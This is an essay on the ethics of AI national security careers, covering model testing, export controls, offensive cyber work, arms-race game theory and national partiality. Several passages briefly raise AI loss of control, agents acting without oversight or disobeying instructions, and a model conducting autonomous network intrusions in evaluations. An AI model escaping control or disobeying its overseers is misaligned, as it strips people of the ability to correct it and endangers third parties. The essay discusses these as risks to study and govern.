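# National security careers in AI: the ethics of serving one state

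## The jobs and the moral question they raise

National security work in AI is paid work on artificial intelligence for, or directly supporting, a state's defence, intelligence or related security functions. Officials, contractors and employees of AI companies all do it. Governments test the most capable models, help guard them against theft, restrict who may buy the chips that run them, and use them in intelligence and war. Career advisers now urge people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI to take such jobs, since governments have powers over the technology that nobody else has. But each job serves one state, and that state may use the work in ways that harm people elsewhere.

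Suppose a government institute offers a security engineer a job testing new AI models for dangerous capabilities. She wants it because she worries about AI. She would find out whether a model can, say, break into a power company's network without human help, and officials would use her findings to press for stronger safeguards before release. The people who run her state's cyber operations would also get her findings and learn from them which models attack best. Should she accept?

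A real vacancy closely resembles this invented case. In August 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs page for people who want to work on pressing world problems, listed a "Senior Cyber Offense Specialist" at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing body in the US Department of Commerce. The salary was $121,785 to $187,093 a year. According to the board's summary, which it labels as AI-generated, the specialist uses exploit development and adversaries' tactics to design tests for frontier models (the most capable ones) and briefs senior officials on the results.

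That description covers only evaluation, but evaluation and operations are closely connected. The US Department of Commerce announced CAISI in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which gave it the task of developing and running evaluations with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, shows how much authority one person holds. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", drawing on a classified test of their cyber abilities. The same officer commands US Cyber Command, which directs military operations in cyberspace.

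### What each kind of job produces

**Testing models.** The worth of a tester's measurements depends on who gets to see them. CAISI's remit covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, which threaten people everywhere. It also includes assessing "adversary" systems, opposing foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome, and helping to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (Associated Press, on ABC News, November 2026) described an office with a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), no permanent leader and $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The office had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that it was now to send informal reports to the White House's own staff.

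Meanwhile, the NSA had taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The White House finalised the programme's framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other testers work directly for the technology's users. In August, Effective Altruism's job board also listed a post at Fort Belvoir, an army base in Virginia, that involves checking the robustness, bias and security of AI systems for national security applications. The person in this post helps the state rely on systems it already intends to use.

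Some national security jobs in AI involve protecting model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Thieves may use exotic methods, such as reading signals that leak from the chips, or an employee may simply copy files to a personal account, as the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours explains in *AI security*. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of the leading laboratories as its own responsibility. In June, President Trump had already directed security agencies to offer willing companies threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Some of these jobs are outside government, such as a "Senior Director, National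 Security" post at the San Francisco organisation Security Level 5, which involves securing AI infrastructure against hostile states and is listed on Effective Altruism's job board at $180,000 to $280,000.

Protecting AI models from theft has the least obvious victim of these jobs, since a stolen model could hurt people in any country. But it also preserves the lead of whichever state hosts the company, so it can contribute to a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond.

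**Drafting export controls.** The drafter writes legal rules on which foreign buyers may get advanced chips and the machines that make them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied such controls to AI models. Mitchell reports in *SCOOP* that the department restricted new models from the American developer Anthropic because of their offensive cyber capabilities, then lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". A tester's findings can therefore become evidence in a dispute over whether people abroad may use a product.

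**Analysing intelligence.** An analyst assesses what other states can do and what they intend. In the June memorandum Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to foreign AI technology and its uses, and to foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness". That remit is wide enough that it could include a friendly country's regulator.

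**Building offensive tools.** Cyber operators rely on flaws in other people's software and on code that exploits those flaws. A targeting tool sifts surveillance data and proposes people or places to strike. These products are meant to harm an opponent, though the harm may be lawful and deserved. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how frontier models could support cyber operations and military planning, and notes that China's People's Liberation Army wants language models throughout its command and intelligence systems. An engineer in Beijing therefore faces much the same choice about building these tools as one in Washington.

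In cyber work, testing an AI model's ability to attack is hard to separate from building that ability, because a good test requires good attacks. For example, the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ranked AI models on a "Cyber Weapon Index" in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It found that a leading model could carry out a complete intrusion into a real network on its own, and concluded that the United States must "create and sustain cyber overmatch", in offence as well as defence. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but anyone with similar test results could reach it.

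**Buying AI for the military.** Procurement officials choose the models, the acceptance tests and the contract terms. They may accept a supplier's usage restrictions, which forbid certain uses, or insist on an "all lawful uses" clause, which allows any use the law permits. Trump's memorandum limits their choices. Agencies must make sure that no company can, without government approval, disable or materially change a system the forces depend on. They must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The main buyer is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.

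Some national security jobs involve supplying government agencies from inside an AI company. OpenAI, for example, advertised on Effective Altruism's job board for someone to lead its cyber evaluations with US government partners, and Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Anthropic engineers with security clearances working inside the NSA to evaluate and harden commercial models. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of its model Mythos because of severe cybersecurity risks. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using it by June. The agency both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so the engineers' work could serve either purpose.

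### The case for taking such a job

80,000 Hours makes the case for taking these jobs in its career review *AI safety in national security* (2026). Governments spend heavily on AI for security, so people who influence that spending influence what gets built and used. States also have the power to stop dangerous misuse. Finally, few insiders know the risks of advanced AI well, so someone who does is unusually useful.

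The last point has some outside support. Horizon, which recruits for government and so has a stake in the shortage, says people who know both AI and a security field are extremely scarce. It also reports that the agency defending civilian federal networks lost about a third of its staff within a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey of practitioners' beliefs about AI, starts from the worry that decision-makers who misjudge the technology will rely on it too much in some areas and dismiss it in others. That worry is a reason to want better-informed insiders, but it doesn't show that one more would change a decision.

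The 80,000 Hours review warns that people in these jobs could do serious harm, for instance by "lending legitimacy" to dangerous uses of AI. A respected safety researcher who approves a system can make it look safer than it is. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems on which lives depend, so lax military standards may weaken civilian ones. The paper also objects that the military push for AI hands life-and-death decisions to technologists instead of legislatures, an objection that still applies to someone who joins in order to be a careful technologist.

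80,000 Hours also warns recruits that they may have no colleague whose main motive is AI safety. Most of the government jobs require US citizenship, and many require a security clearance, which lets people see classified information if they need it for their work. Technical skill often matters less than the ability to write clearly and brief busy people. Recruits must also "be comfortable working alongside the military and serving US interests specifically".

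The review treats being comfortable with serving one country's interests as a matter of personal fit, but it is also a moral matter. Whether someone is comfortable with the work doesn't settle whether it is right to do it or to refuse it. The reasons for taking these jobs are mostly about leverage, and a well-placed insider can advance a bad project as effectively as a good one. A careers adviser in Beijing could give a Chinese engineer all the same reasons, almost unchanged.

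### Aim, means and participation

People arguing about these jobs often treat three separate questions as one: whether the state's aim is just, whether its means are just, and whether a particular person should take part.

Almost everyone shares the tester's aim of keeping criminals from shutting down hospitals with an AI model. The June memorandum states a larger aim, "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", and whether that is just depends on who the adversaries are and what the advantage is for. Even if the aim is sound, her government might pursue it by breaking into a foreign hospital's network to reach one patient's records, which would need its own defence. If the means are sound too, she would still have to ask how close her work is to any harm, what else she could do with her time, and who would take the job if she declined. These questions partly concern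 complicity, or moral responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong.

Whether a state's aim is just, whether its means are acceptable, and whether a particular person should work for it are separate questions. A country fighting off an invasion has a just aim but might still use a targeting tool to shell a residential district. An engineer may have good reason to turn down a decent agency because she can do more for safety at a university. Arguably, someone may also join an institution that does wrong in order to limit that wrong, but only under certain conditions. Defending a democracy is therefore not enough to make an army job acceptable, because the army's means and the person's role also matter. Judging the people who work at an agency that has tortured prisoners likewise requires looking at what each of them does there.

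### Whose interests count, and when force is just

Much of the disagreement about aims is about how much weight to give foreigners' interests. National partiality means giving the interests of one's own country's people more weight than those of other people, and it comes in degrees. If the tester's model finds a flaw in software that runs water systems all over the world, a mildly partial government repairs its own systems first and then warns everyone else, while a strongly partial one repairs its own and keeps quiet so that its hackers can use the flaw abroad. Official policy also shows partiality. Where Trump's memorandum sets out accountability for AI, the safeguards it names are US civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens, although elsewhere it lists less harm to civilians as a benefit of military AI.

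Cosmopolitanism is the view that everyone's interests have equal moral weight, whatever their nationality, so a family in Shenzhen counts as much as one in Ohio. This does not by itself forbid working for a government. A cosmopolitan might take the testing job because safer models protect everyone, or might think that people everywhere do best when each state looks after its own residents, much as children do best when particular adults are responsible for them.

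Just war theory is the body of moral argument about when a state may fight a war and what it may do in one. Its usual conditions for going to war include last resort, a reasonable proportion between the harm and the good, and a just cause, such as defence against attack. In war, it forbids attacks aimed at civilians and limits the incidental harm that attacks on military targets may do to them. These two halves correspond roughly to the questions about aim and means. Traditional writers kept them separate, so a soldier could fight honourably in an unjust war, but some contemporary philosophers reject that separation. The theory fits a targeting tool well but fits the tester's work less well, because much of what her results could contribute to, such as espionage, export controls or a quiet intrusion that destroys nothing, happens in peacetime and falls short of war on most definitions.

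## When making one country safer makes another less safe

A government that only wants to protect its own people can still frighten its neighbours. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of how this happens. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have few precautions that harmless. Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that strong could also cut off Germany's colonies and stop its trade. Germany built a fleet of its own. Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, told the king that the two countries' risks were unequal, because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring the British nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet threatened Britain, but thought the British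 often overlooked how much their own fleet already threatened Germany.

No higher authority makes states keep their promises, so each looks after itself. If one state arms for protection, its rival arms too, because it cannot see the first state's motive and because even a sincere government cannot bind the next one. The first state underestimates how threatening it looks, so it takes this response as proof of hostility and arms further. Both end up spending a great deal without becoming safer.

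Suppose states A and B each decide whether to build an AI system for breaking into the other's power grid and military networks. Higher numbers in the table are better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Jervis took this order of preferences from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Both states here prefer mutual restraint, and A would hold back if it were sure B would too. If A expected B to build, it would also build, because building would then be worth 2 to it and holding back only 1. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. On average, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A, and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half.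 If p is lower, A builds, even though it would prefer that neither state did, and B reasons the same way.

Officials can also overlook the best outcome. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo described what would follow if Britain built one, if Russia did, or if both did, but didn't mention the possibility that neither would.

In Jervis's view, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the fear of being the only one to hold back. If A's networks are easy to defend, B's tools do little damage, and A's score for holding back while B builds might rise from 1 to 1.8. A then holds back as long as it sees more than a one-in-six chance that B will too. If an unprepared state would lose nearly everything, and that score falls to −2, A has to be more than 80% sure that B will hold back. The problem is different if A would gain more from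 attacking a defenceless B than from peace, for example if the table's 3 were a 5. A would then build regardless of what it expected B to do. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone cannot solve, though repeated dealings may.

Jervis identified two conditions that ease this problem. The first is that defence costs less than attack. If a state can offset each dollar of its rival's attacking forces with less than a dollar of defences, each response is smaller than the move that provoked it, and the arms race dies down. The second is that states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A line of forts cannot occupy territory, so a state can usually build one without alarming its neighbours, whereas buying heavy tanks warns them of a possible attack. Jervis called a world with both conditions "doubly stable" and a world with neither "doubly dangerous". Europe before 1914 came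 close to the dangerous kind because its leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured defenders. If the leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, they could have kept their countries secure with strong defences. An honest measurement of whether AI favours attackers or defenders might therefore calm a rivalry, if it favoured defenders and the other side believed it.

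Telling defence from attack is hard with AI, though. The same model can find a flaw for an engineer to repair or a hacker to exploit. Jervis described a similar difficulty with submarines. A state could reassure its rival by giving up the means to hunt the rival's missile submarines, but it might still want to study those means to learn whether its own submarines were safe. The tester at the government institute is in much the same position, since good tests need good attacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. Rival governments are therefore likely to disagree about who is ahead.

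### What rivalry does to precautions

Competitors may also skimp on safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the winner's safety level determines the risk to everyone.

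Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's winning. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = µ/(en), or stay at full safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if that is negative. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

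| Enmity (e) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

With two teams, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to one half. Neither team gains, because both cut their precautions equally and each still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions.

In the model, if two teams with enmity 1 can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. That is awkward for intelligence analysts, whose job is to find out how far along the rival is. But this version of the model also supports getting ahead. The leading team needs only enough speed to stay in front, so its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.2 with enmity 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.4, and so does a lead of 0.4 with enmity 1, so a policy that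 doubled both the lead and the enmity would make nobody safer.

These figures show a direction but aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of µ. Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity and assumed they would go straight to equilibrium. They left out war, theft and treaties, as well as enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's win, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that developers may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator. The objection is fair for everyday reliability but weaker for slow checks against rare catastrophes, which are probably the checks a hurried team would drop.

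### Whether one country should try to lead

Some people conclude from this that a responsible country should get well ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could use part of its lead to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) safe, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. In the same year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, adds the moral reason that the rivalry will shape the technology's ethical character, including its effects on privacy and on the individual's relationship with the state. Someone who gives Americans no special weight could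 still want a democracy to lead for that reason, for the sake of people in China as well.

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, defends a milder position. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he recalled taking office convinced that China meant to overtake America in wealth, technology, military power and diplomacy. The answer was "managed competition", in which the two countries "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to prevent conflict. In a podcast republished by 80,000 Hours, he said that no "grand bargains" would end the rivalry. The best-known guardrail dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues that neither side can safely race ahead without talking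 to the other about such dangers. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) call for a strategy that would work in several possible futures, since nobody knows whether superintelligence is coming or whether China is racing towards it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Chinese spies could erase the American lead by stealing the research, but keeping them out would make an attack more likely. Losing control of an AI able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic, and progress would probably be too fast for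 anyone to develop controls in time. Even if the controls worked, the few people in command of the AI would have decisive power over other Americans. Both countries should therefore prefer that neither builds it. The paper concludes that they face a problem of trust, like the stag hunters, and can escape it if each can check on the other.

A defender of racing can use the same paper to respond. In its illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, building alone 2, a race 1, and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But someone who rates holding back alone at −70, because it leaves the state at an adversary's mercy, would want to be 90% sure. Much of the disagreement is about how bad that outcome would be. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States sees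 a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, with equally bad results. A government that wants above all to survive would build. It would have reason to stop only if inspectors could reduce the chance of China building to below 10%.

*The Manhattan Trap* may overstate the threat of war. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine China or the United States fighting a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, unless the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. An agreement is not close either. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, saw little sign of one in June.

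Still, a country's lead in AI makes people safer only if the country uses it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration, which wants "global AI dominance", cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend. A country that rushes can also weaken itself. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* describes how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed numerical safety limits for nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union. The upper limit was about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Starr's limits applied to power stations, not warheads, but they show that a country can compete hard and still set strict standards.

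The race may also be partly an American invention. On the day after Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the idea that China would not slow down if America did "complete BS". Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if belief in a race spreads. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead states to a moratorium.

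*The Manhattan Trap* seriously weakens the case for a dash to superintelligence, because that case depends on the same assumptions that make the dash so dangerous. It hardly affects Sullivan's position, and the paper itself treats a general technological lead as a different aim. AI may never give anyone a decisive advantage, as a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests. In that case, there is only ordinary competition. The weakness of managed competition is that officials in Beijing cannot easily tell the pursuit of a general lead from a dash to superintelligence.

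### What Beijing fears

In *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago* (Schneider and Chow, 2026), Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China in the Biden administration, discussed Trump's May 2026 summit with Xi. The conversation went back to a British embassy to the Chinese emperor in 1793 and the American opening to China in 1972, and focused on status and Taiwan. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces China's approach to AI back to the role science played in rescuing the country from foreign aggression, and to the Communist Party's need for control. A foreign proposal to slow down AI is bound to sound different to people with that past.

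In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) counts six dangers in the essay, including a threat to the security of the political regime. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the essay's first concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could upset, and its second was cyberattacks. The essay did not mention human extinction. But AI agents that act without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns, according to *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (AFP, 2026).

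Amodei, who had wanted military superiority in 2024, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that same September and said it would need China's cooperation. An analyst told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms (*Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing saw such calls as an attempt to hold China back. Beijing may be wrong about the motive, but its suspicion is easy to understand because China's supply of chips depends on decisions in Washington.

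### Chip controls: withholding or harming

The US Commerce Department controls chip exports through licences. Anyone who wants to ship China a chip that exceeds certain technical limits, mainly on computing performance, has to apply for one, and officials can refuse or attach conditions. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a company in Taiwan may need Washington's permission to supply a company in Shenzhen. Rendall and colleagues report that by October 2026 the government had loosened the controls repeatedly and had allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips into China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing either.

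Anthropic wants the controls tightened. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* summarises the company's two scenarios, in which either America has a commanding lead or China stays neck and neck and "authoritarian AI leadership" follows. The newsletter objects that this assumes everything will be settled within a short window, and that Amodei has already moved that window. In January 2025 he expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and the newer essay focuses on 2028.

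The evidence on whether the controls work is thin. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12 to 14 months to two or three while the controls grew stricter. This is evidence against the claim that the controls stopped China's progress, but they may still have slowed it. Nobody can observe how far China would have got with all the chips it wanted. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, has questioned whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the dangers that American companies debate, which suggests that the gap matters. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip supply chain, an incentive discussed in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*.

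American chipmakers lose sales. Chinese companies pay more or go without, and so do the people who would have used their products. China's army may suffer least, since a government short of chips can supply its forces first and make hospitals and universities wait. The rivalry may also harm other countries, a worry Winter-Levy and Leicht raised in Foreign Affairs (2026).

If an export control leaves a hospital in Chengdu without enough computing power to run a model for reading scans, the official who drafted it may have harmed the hospital's patients or only declined to help them. Most people think it worse to injure someone than to withhold a benefit. An American state laboratory that kept its own chips at home would only be withholding a benefit, like a shopkeeper who won't sell a customer a ladder. Export controls go further, because they stop willing sellers, some of them foreign, from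 dealing with willing buyers. That is more like a shopkeeper who prevents every other shop in town from selling the ladder. It still falls well short of breaking into the hospital's computers, which would take away something the patients already had.

The purpose of the controls also matters. If officials want to keep chips out of military command systems, the patients' loss is a side effect that they should try to limit, perhaps by licensing sales to hospitals. If they want China to be poorer and weaker in general, the loss is intended, and it is much harder to justify, even for a government that is allowed to put its own people first. The controls need less justification than sabotage would, but more than a simple refusal to sell. Because the evidence that they work is so thin, narrow controls are easier to justify than broad ones. There is also a practical reason for care. In the racing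 model, a control that widens America's lead by half and raises enmity by half leaves everyone neither better nor worse off.

### Work that helps the rival too

Some national security work also makes people in the rival state safer. An engineer who discovers how to stop AI agents from disobeying instructions has solved a problem that both China and the United States face. Kevin Xu, a technology investor, told AFP that the two countries' AI safety issues have "more similarities than differences". Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if other cooperation fails, and that it would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it. Even a purely self-interested government has a reason to share such knowledge, because a disaster in a rival's laboratory might spread.

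The overlap has limits. If Chinese officials understand AI safety partly as the security of the regime, a joint project on deepfakes and "social stability" could help the police find dissidents. Work on preventing accidents or keeping nuclear weapons under human control carries less of that risk.

Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, tackles the dilemma directly because a state that would spot cheating early can risk holding back. It also lets each side promise restraint on condition that the other does the same. Katzke and Futerman think it could work, since a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary commercial AI. Inspectors could monitor the electricity, buildings, supply chains and researchers that would give away a secret project. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful because states may not accept enough monitoring, and better algorithms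 may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Even so, an agreement that held for some years would give researchers more time than a race would.

One rough sign that work makes one country safer without making another less safe is that it keeps its value when the rival learns about it. A software fix still protects a water system in Ohio after engineers in Shanghai have installed it too, and an inspection method that both sides understand is more convincing than a secret one. A way of breaking into a system is worth much less once the target knows about it.

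Guarding model weights is harder to classify as defensive or offensive, because a defense can also free a country to act more aggressively. Forts are Jervis's example of a defensive measure, but he also recalled that in 1936 the German foreign minister expected fortifications in the west to change the foreign policies of Central Europe, because France would no longer be able to enter Germany. Similarly, a country whose models nobody can steal is freer to press its advantage, and by the logic of *The Manhattan Trap*, a rival that can no longer catch up by spying has more reason to consider force. The engineer who protects the weights can't determine alone whether her work is defensive, because that depends on what her government does with the lead she preserves.

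## Whether officials may put their own country's people first

Work that looks purely defensive can still protect one country's people by harming another's. Suppose an intelligence analyst is tracking a criminal gang that uses an AI model to shut down hospital computers and demand ransoms. If the gang continues, she expects ten patients in her own country to die over the next year from delayed treatment. Her agency could plant false records of hospitals in a neighbouring country paying ransoms quickly. The gang would attack those hospitals instead, and because they are poorer, she would expect fifteen deaths there.

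Let w be the number of foreign lives that she counts as equal to one life at home. Luring the gang away looks worthwhile if 10w is more than 15, which means w is above 1.5. A cosmopolitan who adds up lives sets w at 1 and leaves the gang where it is. But the weights don't fully settle whether luring the gang away is right. If she expected only five deaths abroad, the same cosmopolitan would lure it away, and many people would still think it wrong to send killers into another country.

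More mildly, the analyst could just help her own country's hospitals first and warn the neighbour's later, or never.

### Duties shared out between states

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin (1988) found that a state may treat its own citizens worse than foreigners in some respects, though people usually assume that it always owes them better treatment. He used customary law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. A government may conscript its citizens, tax them when they live abroad, and let a factory's fumes damage their property, but it may not do these things to foreigners in other countries. At the time, American law capped a nuclear operator's liability for an accident at $560 million. If the Fermi reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada, international law would not have applied that cap to the Canadians' claims.

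One explanation is that a country is a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits, while outsiders have neither. Goodin rejects this because a club run for mutual benefit would expel severely disabled citizens who will always cost more than they contribute, and would give full membership to foreign workers who pay in more than they take out. Countries do neither, and few people would want them to expel disabled citizens.

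Goodin's own account starts with a swimmer drowning off a crowded beach. Everyone there has a duty to help, but if they all dive in, they will get in each other's way and more people may drown. So the beach has a lifeguard, who takes on everyone's general duty as a special duty. Similarly, a hospital assigns each patient to a particular doctor instead of having every doctor spend a little time on every patient. In this view, states divide up the world's people in much the same way, and the special duties of officials are "distributed general duties", with no moral force beyond that of the duties everyone owes to everyone.

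On this account, the analyst may repair her own country's hospitals first, because the neighbouring country has officials whose job is to look after its hospitals. But she may not protect her own by luring the gang across the border to attack the neighbour instead.

Her permission to put her own people first also depends on everyone having a competent protector. People whose state can't or won't protect them become what Goodin calls a "residual responsibility" of all states together, like a patient left off every doctor's list by a clerical error. No single state has to take them all on, but none may press its own citizens' claims hard against them. So if the neighbouring country has no working cyber agency, the analyst should at least warn its hospitals. Goodin thought people and resources were so badly distributed around the world that giving priority to compatriots was "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong".

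McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, objects to arguments of this type. No parents believe that they are responsible for their children merely because that is an efficient way to arrange childcare, or that a better scheme for children in general would release them. Such arguments may also prove too much, since rich people can often do more for poor strangers abroad than those strangers' own compatriots can. Goodin largely accepts this second point. The first is powerful against a theory of families but much less so against a theory of officials, because the analyst acquired her responsibility by appointment and would lose it if she changed jobs.

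### Shared history and gratitude

Other philosophers think compatriots have reasons to care specially about each other that no administrator could reassign. Hurka (1997), in *The Justification of National Partiality*, appeals to shared history. Old friends have reason to care specially about each other because of what they have done and been through together, and compatriots share a similar past, though more loosely. Their tie is weaker than friendship because most of them never meet, so it supports only a moderate preference. It also seems to depend on what the history contains. The citizens of one country may have as long a shared history as those of another, but if they spent much of it plundering their neighbours, the plundering gives them no claim to special care.

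McMahan doubts that similarity between compatriots is enough to justify favouring them. An admirable national character is at best a statistical tendency, which some members of the nation lack and many outsiders have, but people who favour their own nation often believe that its members share one. Racists make a cruder version of the same mistake. Shared values might permit two philosophers who both love argument to favour each other, but couldn't oblige them to, because either philosopher's values could change.

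McMahan finds a stronger basis for favoring compatriots in fair play and gratitude. Compatriots benefit from each other's cooperation and should do their part in return. They have also received a language, institutions and much else from a national project that earlier generations carried on, and they owe it to the nation to continue it. The duty is primarily to the nation, and to particular compatriots only as a result.

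Both accounts explain why the analyst might feel bound to serve her own country's hospitals and not just whichever hospitals need her most. They help her less with the lure. People normally repay a debt of gratitude with their own time and money. Patients in the neighbouring country received nothing from her nation on her behalf, and it is hard to see why they should suffer for her debt.

McMahan reaches a similar limit by looking at families, where partiality is strongest. A parent may buy an expensive present for her own child even though the money would do more good for poorer children. Most people also think she may save her own child from drowning rather than two strangers. But she may not kill an innocent child to obtain organs for two of her own. Partiality counts for most when people hand out benefits, for less when they choose whom to protect, and for very little when they cause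 harm to prevent harm. McMahan expects partiality toward compatriots to be even more restricted, because the tie between them is weaker.

On that scale, helping the hospitals at home first is easy to defend, while the lure falls in the worst category. Never warning the neighbour is harder to defend than helping at home first, because a warning requires little sacrifice and could save fifteen lives. The analyst would have a better case for staying silent if the warning were likely to leak and alert the gang.

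### Harm as a side effect

Even philosophers who defend national partiality set a minimum standard for how foreigners must be treated. Pogge (1996), in *The bounds of nationalism*, accepts that citizens and governments may show more concern for their own country, but argues that this priority is limited and can't justify today's international inequalities. Such a limited preference doesn't permit anyone to harm outsiders. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, values national communities more highly but still requires them to respect foreigners' human rights and treat them fairly.

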